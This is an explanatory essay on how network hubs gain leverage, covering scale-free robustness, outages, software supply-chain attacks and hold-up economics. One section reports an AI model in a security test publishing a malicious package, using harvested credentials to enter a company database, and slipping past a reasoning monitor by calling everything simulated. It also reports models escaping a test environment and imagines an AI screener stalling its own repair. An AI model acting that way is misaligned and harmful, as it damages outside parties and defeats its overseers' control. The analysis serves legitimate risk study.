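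A distribution that falls as a fixed power of k is a power law. Researchers call a network with this kind of distribution scale-free because its nodes have no typical number of ties.

Barabási and Albert checked that both parts of the model mattered. Very well-connected nodes practically disappeared when they dropped the preference for popular nodes. When they kept the preference but stopped adding nodes, ties accumulated until every node was connected to every other. They also reported power laws in real data, including links between web pages and records of which film actors had worked together. *The structure and function of complex networks*, a review, points out that Derek de Solla Price had proposed the same mechanism decades earlier to explain why some scientific papers collect so many citations.

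The model doesn't explain why newcomers prefer popular nodes, but the reason affects how much power a hub has. A web page may attract links just because people see it more often, and anyone who links to it can remove the link without losing anything. A bank joins Swift to reach the other banks that use it, so a bank that left on its own would lose that connection to them.

The model also doesn't produce a hub as dominant as Swift. Its formula gives the largest hub in a network of N nodes roughly m√N ties. With m = 2, the largest hub has 200 ties among 10,000 nodes, or 2% of them, and 2,000 among a million, or 0.2%. Nearly all major banks use Swift. For a hub that dominant to form, newcomers' preference for popular nodes has to be stronger than proportional, or something outside the model has to help, such as the European Commission's competition case against Swift, which the Commission suspended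 in 1997 after Swift committed to changing its admission rules.

### Random failures and targeted attacks

If one node in the six-bank network fails at random, there is a one in seven chance that it is the screener. With 600 banks, the chance would be one in 601. An attacker who knew the network would always target the screener.

Albert, Jeong and Barabási tested this contrast in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000). They simulated two networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 ties. One had ties spread fairly evenly at random, and the other was scale-free. They then removed nodes, either at random or starting with the best-connected, and measured the average shortest path between two nodes and the size of the largest group still connected. They did the same with a map of the internet and a sample of the web.

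| Network | Nodes | Random removal | Best-connected nodes removed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly wired model | 10,000 | Paths lengthen steadily; breaks up at 28% | Much the same |
| Scale-free model | 10,000 | Paths unchanged after losing 5% | Paths double after losing 5%; breaks up at 18% |
| Internet map | 6,209 | Paths unchanged after losing 2.5% | Paths more than triple after losing 2.5%; breaks up at 3% |
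| Web sample | 325,729 | Paths steady after a slight rise | Breaks up at 6.7% |

At the time, only about 0.33% of internet routers were down at any moment, so the random removals far exceeded ordinary failures.

Cohen, Erez and colleagues worked out how much random loss a network can survive in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns* (2000). Suppose you follow a tie from one node to the next. You are ten times as likely to arrive at a node with ten ties as at a node with one, so the nodes you reach are better connected than average. Their average number of ties is κ, the mean of the squared degrees divided by the mean degree. One of those ties is the one you came in on, which leaves κ − 1 ways onward. If a fraction p of all nodes has failed, on average (κ − 1)(1 − p) of these ways still work. Once that number drops below one, the paths peter out and the network falls into small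 pieces. The threshold is therefore

p = 1 − 1/(κ − 1).

A few very large hubs greatly raise the mean of the squares. For a scale-free network of a million nodes with an exponent of 2.5, close to the internet's, κ is about 100 and the threshold is about 99%.

The formula also implies that the table's 28% figure, which Albert and colleagues reported for random failure in evenly wired networks, is probably wrong. A figure near 28% is plausible for targeted removal. But an evenly wired network with four ties per node has a κ of 5, so it should survive the random loss of up to 75% of its nodes. The simpler formula for such networks in the review *Network resilience* (2020), one minus one over the average degree, gives the same answer. Evenly wired networks therefore withstand random failure better than the experiment suggested, but hubs still make a network much more vulnerable to attack than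 to accident.

The 99% figure is also too high for the real internet. *Network robustness and fragility* limits how many ties a node can have and finds a threshold of a little over 80%. *Parameters Affecting the Resilience of Scale-Free Networks to Random Failures* also finds a lower figure, and adds that such models leave out the people who repair faults as they occur.

In a second paper, *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack*, Cohen and colleagues confirmed that scale-free networks break up after losing a small fraction of their best-connected nodes. They also found that paths become much longer shortly before the network breaks up, so an attacker could make communication very slow without cutting anybody off completely.

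### What the critics found

Cohen's formula assumes that, apart from their number of ties, nodes connect at random, but engineers do not build networks that way. In *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet*, Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005) drew several networks whose nodes had the same numbers of ties, arranged differently. In one, the best-connected nodes were in the middle and held the network together. In another, modelled on Abilene, an American academic network, they were at the edge.

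Abilene's core was a mesh of fast links between routers in 11 cities, and each router had only a few links. This is partly because a router can handle a few very fast links or many slow ones, but not many fast ones. Long-distance cables are also expensive, so engineers combine the traffic of many users before sending it across the country. A router with hundreds of links is therefore likely to be in a local network, connecting homes or offices, and losing it cuts off only those users.

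The network with hubs in the middle could carry only about 4.9 billion bits per second because its hubs became congested, while the Abilene-like network could carry 576 billion. Even after substantial damage, the Abilene-like network outperformed the other network undamaged. The Abilene-like network's weakest points were core routers with few connections.

The two results do not directly contradict each other, because Albert and colleagues used a map of whole networks, such as those of internet providers, whereas Doyle and colleagues wrote about individual routers. But later work on maps of whole networks also found that the number of ties is a poor guide. *Uncovering the Dependence of Cascading Failures on Network Topology* rewired three such maps by computer and simulated attacks on them. How well a network survived also depended on features such as whether its best-connected members had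 ties to one another.

Statisticians objected to the power law. Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, tested 928 network data sets from biology, technology, transport and social life. Only 4% met their strictest definition of scale-free, and 49% did not meet even the weakest. In 88% of cases, a log-normal distribution, which can also produce very large hubs, fitted the data at least as well as a power law. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) replied that many networks do look scale-free once the analysis allows for the data sets being finite samples.

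The exact formula for how ties are distributed hardly matters for questions of power. Holme (2019) argues in *Rare and everywhere* that it matters far more whether a network has a heavy tail, meaning that some nodes have vastly more ties than most. A bank that cannot pay anyone without Swift is just as dependent on it whether or not the network is log-normal.

The criticism by Doyle and colleagues is more serious, because it shows that a node can have many connections without being indispensable. A router at the edge of a network can have hundreds of ties while carrying little of the network's traffic. Anyone who claims that an AI system has power because thousands of firms use it still has to show what those firms would lose without it, and how quickly they could get that elsewhere.

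The limits that keep hubs out of the internet's physical core apply much less to the services that run on it. Doyle and colleagues note that links between web pages face almost no such constraints. A router has a limited number of sockets, but a cloud company can keep adding customers by renting out more servers, and an AI model provider can keep adding them as long as it has enough computing power. Hubs in these services can therefore grow very large.

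### Hubs among AI agents

The launch of Moltbook in January 2026 let researchers study whether AI agents form hubs among themselves. Moltbook is a discussion site, like Reddit, where AI agents post and comment and humans are supposed to only watch.

Attention became concentrated almost at once. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) studied a site's first 12 days, covering 20,040 posts and 15,083 active accounts. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one party has everything, was 0.60 for posts per account but 0.992 for upvotes received. Only about 1% of commenting ties went both ways. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also found prominent hubs and little reciprocity, and cites another study in which the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes.

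Accounts that arrived early collected more upvotes, as preferential attachment predicts. But Price and colleagues did not correct for the extra time those accounts had been active, so this is weak evidence for the mechanism.

Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-Based Social Networks*, repeated the removal experiment on a larger Moltbook dataset of 39,924 accounts and 1.5 million comments. They treated a comment as a tie between two accounts. The typical account received comments from 6 others, and the most popular from 1,031. A densely connected core of 343 accounts made up 0.9% of the network. The table shows the size of the largest connected group after each round of removals, relative to its original size.

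| Accounts removed | At random | Most commented-on first | Widest-ranging commenters first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 98% | 75% |
| 5% | 94% | 73% | 59% |
| 10% | 86% | 64% | 45% |
| 20% | 78% | 49% | 15% |

Removing 20% of accounts at random left nearly all the rest connected. But removing the 1% of accounts (about 400) that had commented on the most other accounts detached more than 9,000 others. Sodano and colleagues conclude that the network depends more on agents that start interactions than on those that merely attract attention. They also say the network is not strictly scale-free.

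It is less clear that this amounts to power. One account wrote 120,969 comments, almost 8% of the total. Many of the detached accounts had probably received a comment or two from very active accounts like this one and had little other contact with anyone. They would lose very little if the comments stopped. The chokepoint on Moltbook is the company that runs the site, since every comment passes through its servers and it can delete any account. Some of these "agents" may also have been people, because checks on who was behind each account were weak.

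Swift took decades to become dominant, whereas attention on Moltbook was extremely unequal within 12 days. If AI agents come to choose software, suppliers or trading partners for companies, and they favour whatever other agents already use, new hubs could form before anyone has considered whether to depend on them. Moltbook doesn't show that agents would choose this way when money is at stake.

### Seven outages

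The simulations remove a node permanently and count the fragments the network breaks into. When a real hub fails, engineers start repairing it within minutes and its users look for ways around it. Outages are natural experiments on what users lose until the hub is repaired or they find an alternative.

The company Dyn ran part of the internet's address system, which translates names such as twitter.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. On 21 October 2016, attackers flooded it with traffic from up to 100,000 hijacked devices, by Dyn's estimate (*Maybe 100,000 hijacked devices used in cyber attack*, 2016). Many people could not reach Twitter, Netflix or Reddit, although nobody had attacked those sites. CIO Dive reported that the attack on Dyn came in three waves and that its whole system was never down at the same time.

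Amazon's S3 service stores files for other companies' websites. Amazon Web Services' *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017) explains that an employee trying to fix a slow billing system mistyped a command and removed too many servers. CBS News' *Amazon Web Services outage causes widespread internet problems* reports trouble at thousands of websites and apps. ThousandEyes' *AWS S3 outage likely caused by internal network issue* (2017), based on measurements from outside Amazon, puts the complete outage at about three hours. Full recovery took more than four hours.

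The operators in the other five cases also published accounts of what went wrong, and most of the causes and durations below come from those accounts. The loss estimates come mainly from Cyence and Parametrix, two firms that model such risks for insurers. These estimates cover different groups of companies, so they are not strictly comparable. The Facebook figure is six hours of the company's average revenue that quarter.

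| Outage | Cause | Reach | Duration | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyn, October 2016 | Deliberate flood of traffic | Twitter, Netflix, Reddit, Spotify and others | About two hours, then about one more | No firm figure |
| Amazon S3, February 2017 | Mistyped command | Thousands of websites and apps | Just over 4 hours | $150 million (large US companies) |
| Fastly, June 2021 | A customer's valid change of settings triggered a hidden bug | 85% of Fastly's network returned errors | 49 minutes until 95% had recovered | No firm figure |
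| Facebook, October 2021 | Maintenance command disconnected its data centres | Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, with billions of users | About 6 hours | About $90 million (Facebook's own revenue) |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Faulty update to security software | About 8.5 million Windows computers | 78 minutes to withdraw the update, days to repair the computers | $5.4 billion (Fortune 500, without Microsoft) |
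| Amazon, October 2025 | Two automated processes clashed and erased a database's address | Snapchat, Venmo, Signal and many others | About 14.5 hours | $500–650 million (US companies) |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | An oversized file crashed the software that handles traffic | ChatGPT, X and many other sites | About 3 hours for most traffic, nearly 6 in all | No firm figure |

The CrowdStrike outage was by far the most expensive of these, though Microsoft estimated that it affected less than 1% of Windows computers. Those computers included machines that airlines, hospitals and banks relied on, which fits the critics' point that what a node does matters more than how many ties it has.

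Doyle and colleagues argue that the internet copes well with parts that "fail off", meaning that they disappear, because traffic goes around them. It copes badly with parts that "fail on", meaning that they keep running and do harm through channels that others trust. The CrowdStrike case illustrates the second kind of failure, since the company's servers kept delivering updates and one update crashed the computers that installed it.

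Cloudflare's outage was similar and involved an AI system at a hub. The oversized file was part of the input to a machine-learning model that classifies website visitors as people or programs. Cloudflare's systems sent the file to machines across its network, where it exceeded a fixed limit and crashed the software. So much traffic depended on the model that a faulty input was enough to cause the outage, even though the model had not made a classification error. In *SoK*, a review of AI in critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) warn that shared AI components can expose otherwise independent organisations to the same failure.

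### From accident to leverage

None of these outages gave anyone control over the affected companies. The Fastly customer whose settings brought down much of the web for most of an hour gained nothing and could not have made demands, because it had no way to choose whom the fault affected or to end it in return for a concession. Amazon and Facebook controlled their own systems, but their outages hurt them too. Facebook lost advertising revenue, and Amazon could not update its status page for about two hours in 2017 because the page depended on S3.

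The loss estimates are also a poor guide to how much power a supplier would gain by threatening to withdraw its service. Hourly losses would have changed in a longer S3 outage, rising perhaps as companies ran out of cash or stock, or falling as they moved their files elsewhere. A week's outage might therefore have cost much more or less than the $6 billion implied by a rate of $150 million in four hours. Most customers just wait during a short accidental outage because they expect the service to come back, but they would start replacing a supplier that threatened to withdraw it for good.

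Nearly all these outages ended quickly because everyone who could repair the hub wanted to. The exception is Dyn, where attackers were working against the engineers. *The massive DDoS attack that almost brought down US internet* (IBTimes UK, 2016) reports that they struck again only hours after Dyn announced that its services were back. Dyn still got the attack under control the same day.

Facebook's engineers struggled to fix the outage even though nobody was trying to stop them. The failed network also carried the tools they would normally have used to diagnose the problem, so they had to send people to the data centres, where strict security slowed them down. An AI system that ran both a hub and the tools for repairing it could cause similar delays on purpose. If the banks' payment screener also managed their incident reports and controlled access to its own backups, the provider might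 need days rather than hours to restore an earlier version.

A deliberate stoppage would also bring a response that an accident does not. After the attack, Dyn worked with other companies on their defences, and Dyn (2016) left out some details because of an ongoing investigation. In December 2020, a person who had been a minor at the time of the attack pleaded guilty to taking part. The Amazon outage called for no such investigation because an employee had caused it by mistyping a command. Banks would probably disconnect an AI system that held up payments on purpose, and the authorities might order other banks to do the same as a precaution.

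For this to happen, someone has to recognise that the stoppage is deliberate. If the screener stopped working, the banks would most likely assume a fault and ask the provider to restart it. Cloudflare's engineers made the opposite mistake in November 2025, when they at first suspected an attack because the errors came and went as good and bad versions of the file alternated. While the screener was down, the banks would have to hold all payments or let some through unchecked. At ten million payments a day, a six-hour stoppage would affect 2.5 million. If the banks had rehearsed a response, such as releasing small payments and holding large ones, they could get through the day without making concessions to the screener.

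## Can an actor with few resources seize a position instead of building one?

Swift took decades to become the hub of international payments. An attacker who breaks into a company that is already a hub can skip that work. Software suppliers are a common target because customers install the software these suppliers send.

Most companies let important programs update themselves, since old versions may have flaws that criminals already know about. Few customers can inspect an update. A supplier with 10,000 customers can therefore put new code on 10,000 networks overnight, and so can anyone who secretly alters the update before it goes out.

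Package repositories, such as PyPI for the Python language and npm for JavaScript, work in a similar way. They are free online libraries from which programmers take ready-made pieces of code called packages. One package often needs dozens of others, so a company may be running code written by people nobody there has heard of.

An attacker who wanted to get into all six banks that share a payment screener would probably find it easier to break into the screener's maker and wait for its next update than to break into each bank. The table compares five attacks of this general kind with a 2026 case in which the intruder was an AI model.

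| Case | Apparent resources | Within reach | Actually exploited | Time to discovery | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | Russian military intelligence; about six months' work | About 1 million computers in Ukraine | Perhaps 500,000 computers in Ukraine, and more abroad | Two to three months after the first altered update | About $10,000 in ransom; heavy damage to Ukraine |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Russian foreign intelligence; perhaps 1,000 engineers | Up to 18,000 customers | Fewer than 100 customers | Almost nine months | Files and email of governments and companies |
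| Kaseya, 2021 | A criminal gang | At least 800,000 small businesses | Up to 1,500 businesses | Hours | Nothing from Kaseya; perhaps some ransoms from victims |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | Unknown; over two years' work | Test versions of several Linux systems | None known | About five weeks after the first altered release | None known |
| Shai-Hulud worm, 2025 | Unknown | Users of more than 500 packages | Unknown | About a day | Developers' passwords and keys |
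| Claude Mythos 5, 2026 | One AI model; at most 34 hours' work | 15 systems that installed its package | One company | Under an hour | Access to that company's database |

### The same hackers with and without a supplier

On 27 June 2017, a program called NotPetya began destroying data on computers in Ukraine, and soon around the world. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* attributes it to Sandworm, a unit of Russian military intelligence. Sandworm had broken into the company that made M.E.Doc, an accounting program. Reuters' *Petya-Infected Computers Can Spread Ransomware Simply by Sharing Networks* (2017) reported that 80% of Ukrainian companies used M.E.Doc.

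Sandworm had already attacked Ukraine's power grid twice without going through a supplier. According to Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma*, the group spent 19 months preparing the 2015 attack, which cut off electricity to 230,000 people, and the power companies restored it within six hours. The second attack took 31 months to prepare, and the power was back in 75 minutes. NotPetya took only six months to prepare. A security expert who helped with the clean-up estimated that it disabled 500,000 computers in Ukraine alone, and another called it "technically simple".

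Since the group was the same, this is fairly good evidence that a position can multiply what a given level of skill achieves. The comparison isn't perfect, because destroying data is easier than operating an unfamiliar substation. NotPetya also spread from computer to computer partly with leaked tools that the US National Security Agency had developed (Fry and Rebo, 2020, *Summary*), so Sandworm had borrowed some of its capability as well as its position.

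The attackers also lost control of NotPetya, which reached organisations in 65 countries, including Russia's own state oil company, Rosneft. A hospital group in Pennsylvania lost access to its most important computer systems for about a week. Minárik's *NotPetya (2017)* estimates worldwide losses at more than $10 billion. The ransom demand was a pretence, since even the attackers could not have restored the data.

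NotPetya cut Ukraine's output in 2017 by about 0.5%, but Maschmeyer finds no measurable progress towards Russia's goals. Ukraine kept moving closer to the European Union, and the United States imposed sanctions on Russia. Maschmeyer argues that hackers must trade off speed, intensity and control. Sandworm's next attack, BadRabbit, took twice as long to prepare and was easier to control, but it hit only about 200 targets and achieved almost nothing. Healey (2022) objects that Maschmeyer ignores several key factors when he argues that cyber operations have limited use. Still, there is strong evidence that the attackers lost control of NotPetya.

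### Why the SolarWinds attackers used so little of their access

SolarWinds, a Texas company, makes Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their networks. *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response* (2021), from the US Government Accountability Office, attributes the attack to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. The attackers were inside the company's network by January 2019 at the latest. They tested their method with harmless code that October, and customers began receiving altered updates in March 2020.

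Up to 18,000 customers downloaded a tampered SolarWinds update, but the company estimates that the attackers hacked fewer than 100 of them, or about one in 180. CISA (2021), the American cybersecurity agency, also said that the attackers followed up on only a much smaller number. The White House counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies among the victims, slightly more than SolarWinds' figure, perhaps because the attackers also used flaws in other suppliers' products.

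The attackers could not reach every customer who downloaded the update. Some never installed it, and others installed it on machines with no internet connection. But the attackers also left alone most of the customers they could reach, probably for two reasons.

Labour is one constraint, because somebody has to work through a ministry's email and recognise what matters. Defense One's *Tech exec to Congress* (2021) reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the US Senate the operation had taken at least 1,000 skilled engineers. That would be roughly ten for every victim. Smith's estimate is rough, and Microsoft was itself a victim, so it had some reason to make the attackers sound formidable.

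The other is secrecy. Suppose each victim independently has one chance in 1,000 of noticing the intruders and raising the alarm. With 100 victims, the attackers have about a 90% chance of staying hidden. With 18,000, their chance is about one in 66 million.

Even 100 victims were too many for the intrusion to stay hidden. One of them, the security firm FireEye, detected the intruders in its own systems in November 2020. On 13 December the US government ordered agencies to disconnect the software. Maschmeyer explains in Lawfare that hidden access is easy to neutralise once discovered, because the victim can change passwords, repair flaws and remove the hostile code.

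The attackers still gained complete access to files and email at the organisations they chose, according to Fox (2021), in *U.S. still unraveling 'sophisticated' hack of 9 government agencies*. This gave them the panopticon effect without any legal authority over the hub, but only until someone noticed. AI models could do much of the reading, so a future attacker with a small staff might be able to exploit thousands of victims, though each additional victim would still raise the risk of discovery.

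### Criminals and worms

Kaseya makes software that IT firms use to manage the computers of small businesses. In July 2021 the criminal gang REvil exploited an unknown flaw in this software to lock the data of hundreds of those businesses. The Swedish supermarket chain Coop closed most of its shops because its tills stopped working. Within hours, Kaseya told its customers to switch off their servers, which probably stopped the attack from spreading further.

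Unlike Sandworm, REvil could give the data back, so it could bargain. It asked for $70 million for a key that would unlock all the data. About three weeks later, Kaseya obtained a key from a third party and said it had paid no ransom.

In September 2025, a self-copying program, or worm, called Shai-Hulud spread through npm without anyone choosing its victims. It moved from one developer's packages to another's, collecting passwords and keys. A second version in November exposed such secrets in more than 25,000 online code repositories. Trust Wallet, a cryptocurrency company, later said that this had probably given thieves the keys they used to steal about $8.5 million from its users. Most of the exposed secrets have not been linked to any theft.

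Woodward and Rogoyski cite a June 2026 report of another worm, Miasma, that affected both AI coding tools and code stores. They warn that AI agents can unwittingly carry malicious code from poisoned stores into new programs, and that the effects may take weeks or months to appear. If agents choose and install packages for their users, even fewer people will look at what is installed.

### Earning a position and losing it

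The person behind the XZ Utils attack offered to help the supplier instead of breaking in. XZ Utils is a compression program found in most versions of Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet. For years, one unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. In late 2021, the attacker began sending him useful improvements under the name Jia Tan. Other accounts, probably fake, complained that Collin was too slow and urged him to share the work.

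Collin gradually gave Jia Tan control over releases. In February 2024 Jia Tan published a version with a hidden way into the computers running it. Several Linux systems had included it in their test versions, and it would probably have reached a great many servers within months.

In late March Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on his test machine were taking about half a second longer. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published a warning on 29 March. The Linux projects quickly withdrew the affected versions, and Jia Tan lost a position that had taken more than two years to earn. Nobody has publicly established who was behind the name, though many researchers suspect a state.

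Freund was not looking for an attack, and another engineer might have put up with the delay. Known cases can't show that such attacks usually fail, because they exclude any attacker who earned a position in the same way and went unnoticed.

AI could make this approach easier, because one model could send helpful improvements to hundreds of projects at once. But providers now replace their models every few months, so an AI system with a plan as long as Jia Tan's would need some way to pass it on to its successors.

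### An AI model publishes a malicious package

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. In each test, a model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left the connection open. The models were running without the safeguards that normally block hacking.

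In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to reach its fictional target by publishing a malicious package on PyPI. It spent most of the run trying to open an account there. It looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, and when that failed, it found a free email service instead.

Fifteen outside systems installed the package. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that test new packages. The model used login details from one of these systems to get into that company's live database. PyPI's security systems removed the package within an hour, and the session ran out while the model was preparing another.

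A single copy of a model, with no money and no accomplices, got a package into a repository that programmers all over the world use. But it had very little reach. The package was new and lacked the reputation of a trusted supplier, and the systems that installed it were there to catch packages like it.

Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt to evade oversight, so the case is not evidence that AI systems seek positions for their own sake. Mythos 5 tried to get the package onto PyPI only because it expected the fictional company to install it. But a system with no interest in power may still take a position as a step towards another goal, and that can harm people outside the task.

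It is harder to say whether the model understood what it was doing. Early on, it wrote that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real, but it then concluded that everything was simulated. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the incidents known at that point as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, the company had revised this view and also blamed biased reasoning and recklessness.

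Researchers replayed parts of the run with small changes. In some replays, they added signs that the internet was real just before the model committed to its plan. The share of replays in which it acknowledged this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

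In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as planting a malicious package, in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. These rates probably overstate the danger in ordinary use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. But such behaviour does not depend on a mistaken set-up. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate British test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after the testers deliberately gave it internet access.

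One of Anthropic's monitoring systems would probably have missed the PyPI case. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, in which the model called everything a simulation, compared with about 50% when the reasoning was removed. Anthropic was assessing its own models, and it has agreed to let METR, an independent evaluation organisation, investigate too.

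### How much capability did it take?

An attacker who gets into a supplier doesn't have to break into each customer separately, but getting into the supplier can itself be hard. At SolarWinds it took great skill. The XZ Utils attack took good programming and years of convincing behaviour. NotPetya took less skill, partly because M.E.Doc's maker had neglected its servers, but an experienced military unit still carried it out. None of these cases shows that an unskilled attacker can seize an important position.

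Claude's intrusions are a partial exception, since the models used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. But Mythos 5 was among the most capable models at the time. OpenAI's models went further in July 2026, when they used a previously unknown flaw to escape a test environment and then reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Woodward and Rogoyski think this happened mainly because the people running the test failed to contain the models.

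This kind of skill is becoming much cheaper. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in early 2026 a full attempt at one simulated attack on a company cost about £65 in AI use. By July the strongest models completed another simulated intrusion, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in six or seven tries out of ten. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can download, succeeded in one try out of ten. The test networks were weakly defended, and suppliers can make themselves harder to attack. SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments and compares the results, so an attacker would have to alter all three in the same way.

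The six banks have already let their payment screener in, so it would not have to break in. Its situation is closer to that of Jia Tan, who got control of XZ Utils by doing useful work. If the screener began to misuse the banks' trust, a clerk who wondered why one customer's payments were always late might be enough to expose it.

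## How much can an indispensable supplier demand?

A supplier can openly ask its customers for more money, whereas attackers who break into the supplier have to hide from them. How much the supplier gets depends on what its customers could do instead of paying.

Suppose the payment screener costs nothing to run and is worth 100 to bank F over a three-year contract. The best rival product would leave F with 60 after all its costs, so F and the provider together gain 40 by dealing with each other. If they split that gain evenly, the provider charges 20 and F keeps 80.

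F now connects the screener to its systems and trains its staff to use it. Switching to the rival would cost 30, which reduces the value of F's alternative from 60 to 30. The gain from staying together is now 70, and an even split gives the provider 35. The provider receives 15 more than before, half of F's switching cost, although the screener is no better at catching fraud.

If F foresees this, it may never install the screener. It expects 65 from the provider and 60 from the rival, so it will refuse if installation costs more than 5. Both sides then lose a deal that would have created up to 40. The even split is an assumption. If the provider could make one final offer and stick to it, F would accept anything that left it slightly more than 30, and the provider would take almost 70.

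### Quasi-rents and gaps in contracts

Economists call this problem hold-up, in which one side demands better terms after the other has made investments it would lose by leaving. The classic account is *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978). In its example, a printer installs a press for a publisher that agrees to pay $5,500 a day, which just covers $4,000 for the press and $1,500 for running it. Once the press is in place, the next-best customer would pay only $3,500, so the publisher can push the price down almost that far without losing the printer.

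The press earns the printer $4,000 a day beyond its running costs and would bring in $1,000 a day if moved elsewhere. The difference of $3,000 is the printer's quasi-rent. The publisher can take only $2,000 of it, because the printer could accept the other customer's offer instead. In this case the customer exploits the supplier, but the printer could also exploit the publisher, for example by inventing a breakdown just before a deadline and asking for more money to fix it.

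Neither side needs a monopoly to have this kind of leverage. Many printers may have competed for the job, but the publisher can't easily replace the one whose press it has come to rely on. Likewise, competition between AI companies protects a bank while it is choosing an AI screener, but much less after it has chosen one.

A supplier can also demand more when its customer can't wait for a replacement. Klein and colleagues note that newspapers generally own their presses while book publishers generally do not, since a book can wait for a printer in another city. Payment screening is like newspaper printing because banks need an answer within a second, while using an AI model to help draft a bank's annual report is closer to book printing because the work can wait.

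A contract could fix the screener's price at 20, but no contract covers everything that might happen. The economist Oliver Williamson called the exploitation of such gaps opportunism, which he defined as "self-interest seeking with guile". Klein (2009), in *Asset specificity and holdups*, finds this misleading because a hold-up requires no deception. An unforeseen change is enough if the side that profits from it doesn't have too much reputation to lose. For example, F's provider could openly announce a higher price for something the contract left out.

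### Did Fisher Body hold up General Motors?

The best-known example in economics is a dispute between General Motors and Fisher Body, which made car bodies. In 1919 General Motors agreed to buy nearly all its closed bodies from Fisher for ten years, at cost plus 17.6%. It also bought 60% of Fisher's shares, but for five years a voting trust prevented it from using them to overrule the Fisher brothers.

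According to Klein and colleagues, the agreement was meant to protect Fisher's investment in specialised machines, but it left General Motors vulnerable when demand for closed cars rose. Fisher refused to build its plants next to General Motors' assembly plants. Klein later added that Fisher used too much labour because every dollar of wages earned it another 17.6 cents. General Motors found the relationship intolerable and bought the rest of the company in 1926.

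Ronald Coase, whose 1937 article on why firms exist had inspired this research, checked where the plants were. *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors* (Coase, 2000) reports that the body plants Fisher built from 1922 to 1925, in places such as Flint, Lansing and St. Louis, were near General Motors plants. Coase also thought it absurd that General Motors would have kept promoting the Fisher brothers if they had been cheating it. He pointed as well to A. O. Smith, a Milwaukee company that made car frames in a highly automated plant, mainly for General Motors. The two companies had worked together harmoniously for decades without merging.

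Coase later called the hold-up a "tale" that "never happened", as Klein quotes him in Organizations and Markets' *Ben Klein's Reply to Coase* (2007). Klein now accepts that Fisher did not put its plants in the wrong places, but he thinks it threatened to. In 1922 General Motors asked for small body plants beside its assembly plants, which the contract did not cover. Fisher agreed, but General Motors had to put up half the new capital. The 17.6% was supposed to give Fisher a return on its own capital, so Fisher was now also earning a return on General Motors' money.

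Brooks, who had been Coase's research assistant on the case, replies in *The holdup game* (2020) that Fisher had good reason to ask for compensation. The company supplied other carmakers from large plants in Detroit and Cleveland, and small plants beside Chevrolet's factories would have weakened its position with them. Other scholars explain the merger without hold-up, for example by better coordination of production and shared learning (Organizations and Markets, *Coase and the Myth of Fisher Body*, 2006).

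The original story is wrong about the plants. It is harder to settle whether Fisher's terms in 1922 were a hold-up or a fair price, because that depends on what Fisher would have lost by agreeing without compensation. Bank F would have the same difficulty judging its provider's terms if the provider asked for more money to screen a new kind of payment and cited the cost of computing. The theory does not depend on this case, and Klein cites another economist's review that calls the evidence linking specialised investments to mergers one of the great successes of its field.

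### Power as the gap between two options

A government can use a supplier's position to demand more than money. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025), in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, define power much as Strange defined relational power, as getting others to do what they otherwise would not. That might mean paying a higher price, but it could also mean dropping a trading partner or changing a policy. The target goes along only if this condition, called the participation constraint, holds:

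value of accepting − cost of the demand ≥ value of refusing

The target's outside option is the value it gets by refusing. The supplier's power is the gap between that value and what the target gets by keeping the supplier, before anyone has demanded anything. When the screener costs 20, F gets 80 by keeping it and 30 by leaving, so the gap is 50.

A joint threat covers several relationships at once. China's Belt and Road Initiative, for example, combines loans, building projects and access to manufactured goods. Clayton and colleagues point out that a country that defaults on the loans risks losing all three. If F would also lose 10 without the provider's coding assistant, the provider could demand up to 60 by threatening to withdraw both products. The limit would be higher still if F had been counting on the assistant to help build a new screener.

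The same economists develop this into a model of the world economy in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026). A powerful state, which they call a hegemon, makes each foreign firm a final offer and so takes the whole gap. In the model, the hegemon loses nothing by punishing a single small firm that refuses. With the six banks, however, the provider would lose its largest customer if it cut off C.

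*Economic Power in International Trade* (Bhattathiripad and Veetil, 2026) simulates a break in trade between each pair of 80 economies and compares the losses on both sides. In the median pair, one side lost more than four times as much as the other, relative to the size of its economy. The United States had the smaller relative loss against all 79 others, and China against all but one, largely because the same lost trade is a smaller share of a larger economy. By the same reasoning, an AI company with thousands of customers risks little by cutting off one of them, while a start-up that depends on one large bank for its revenue has more to lose from a break than the bank does.

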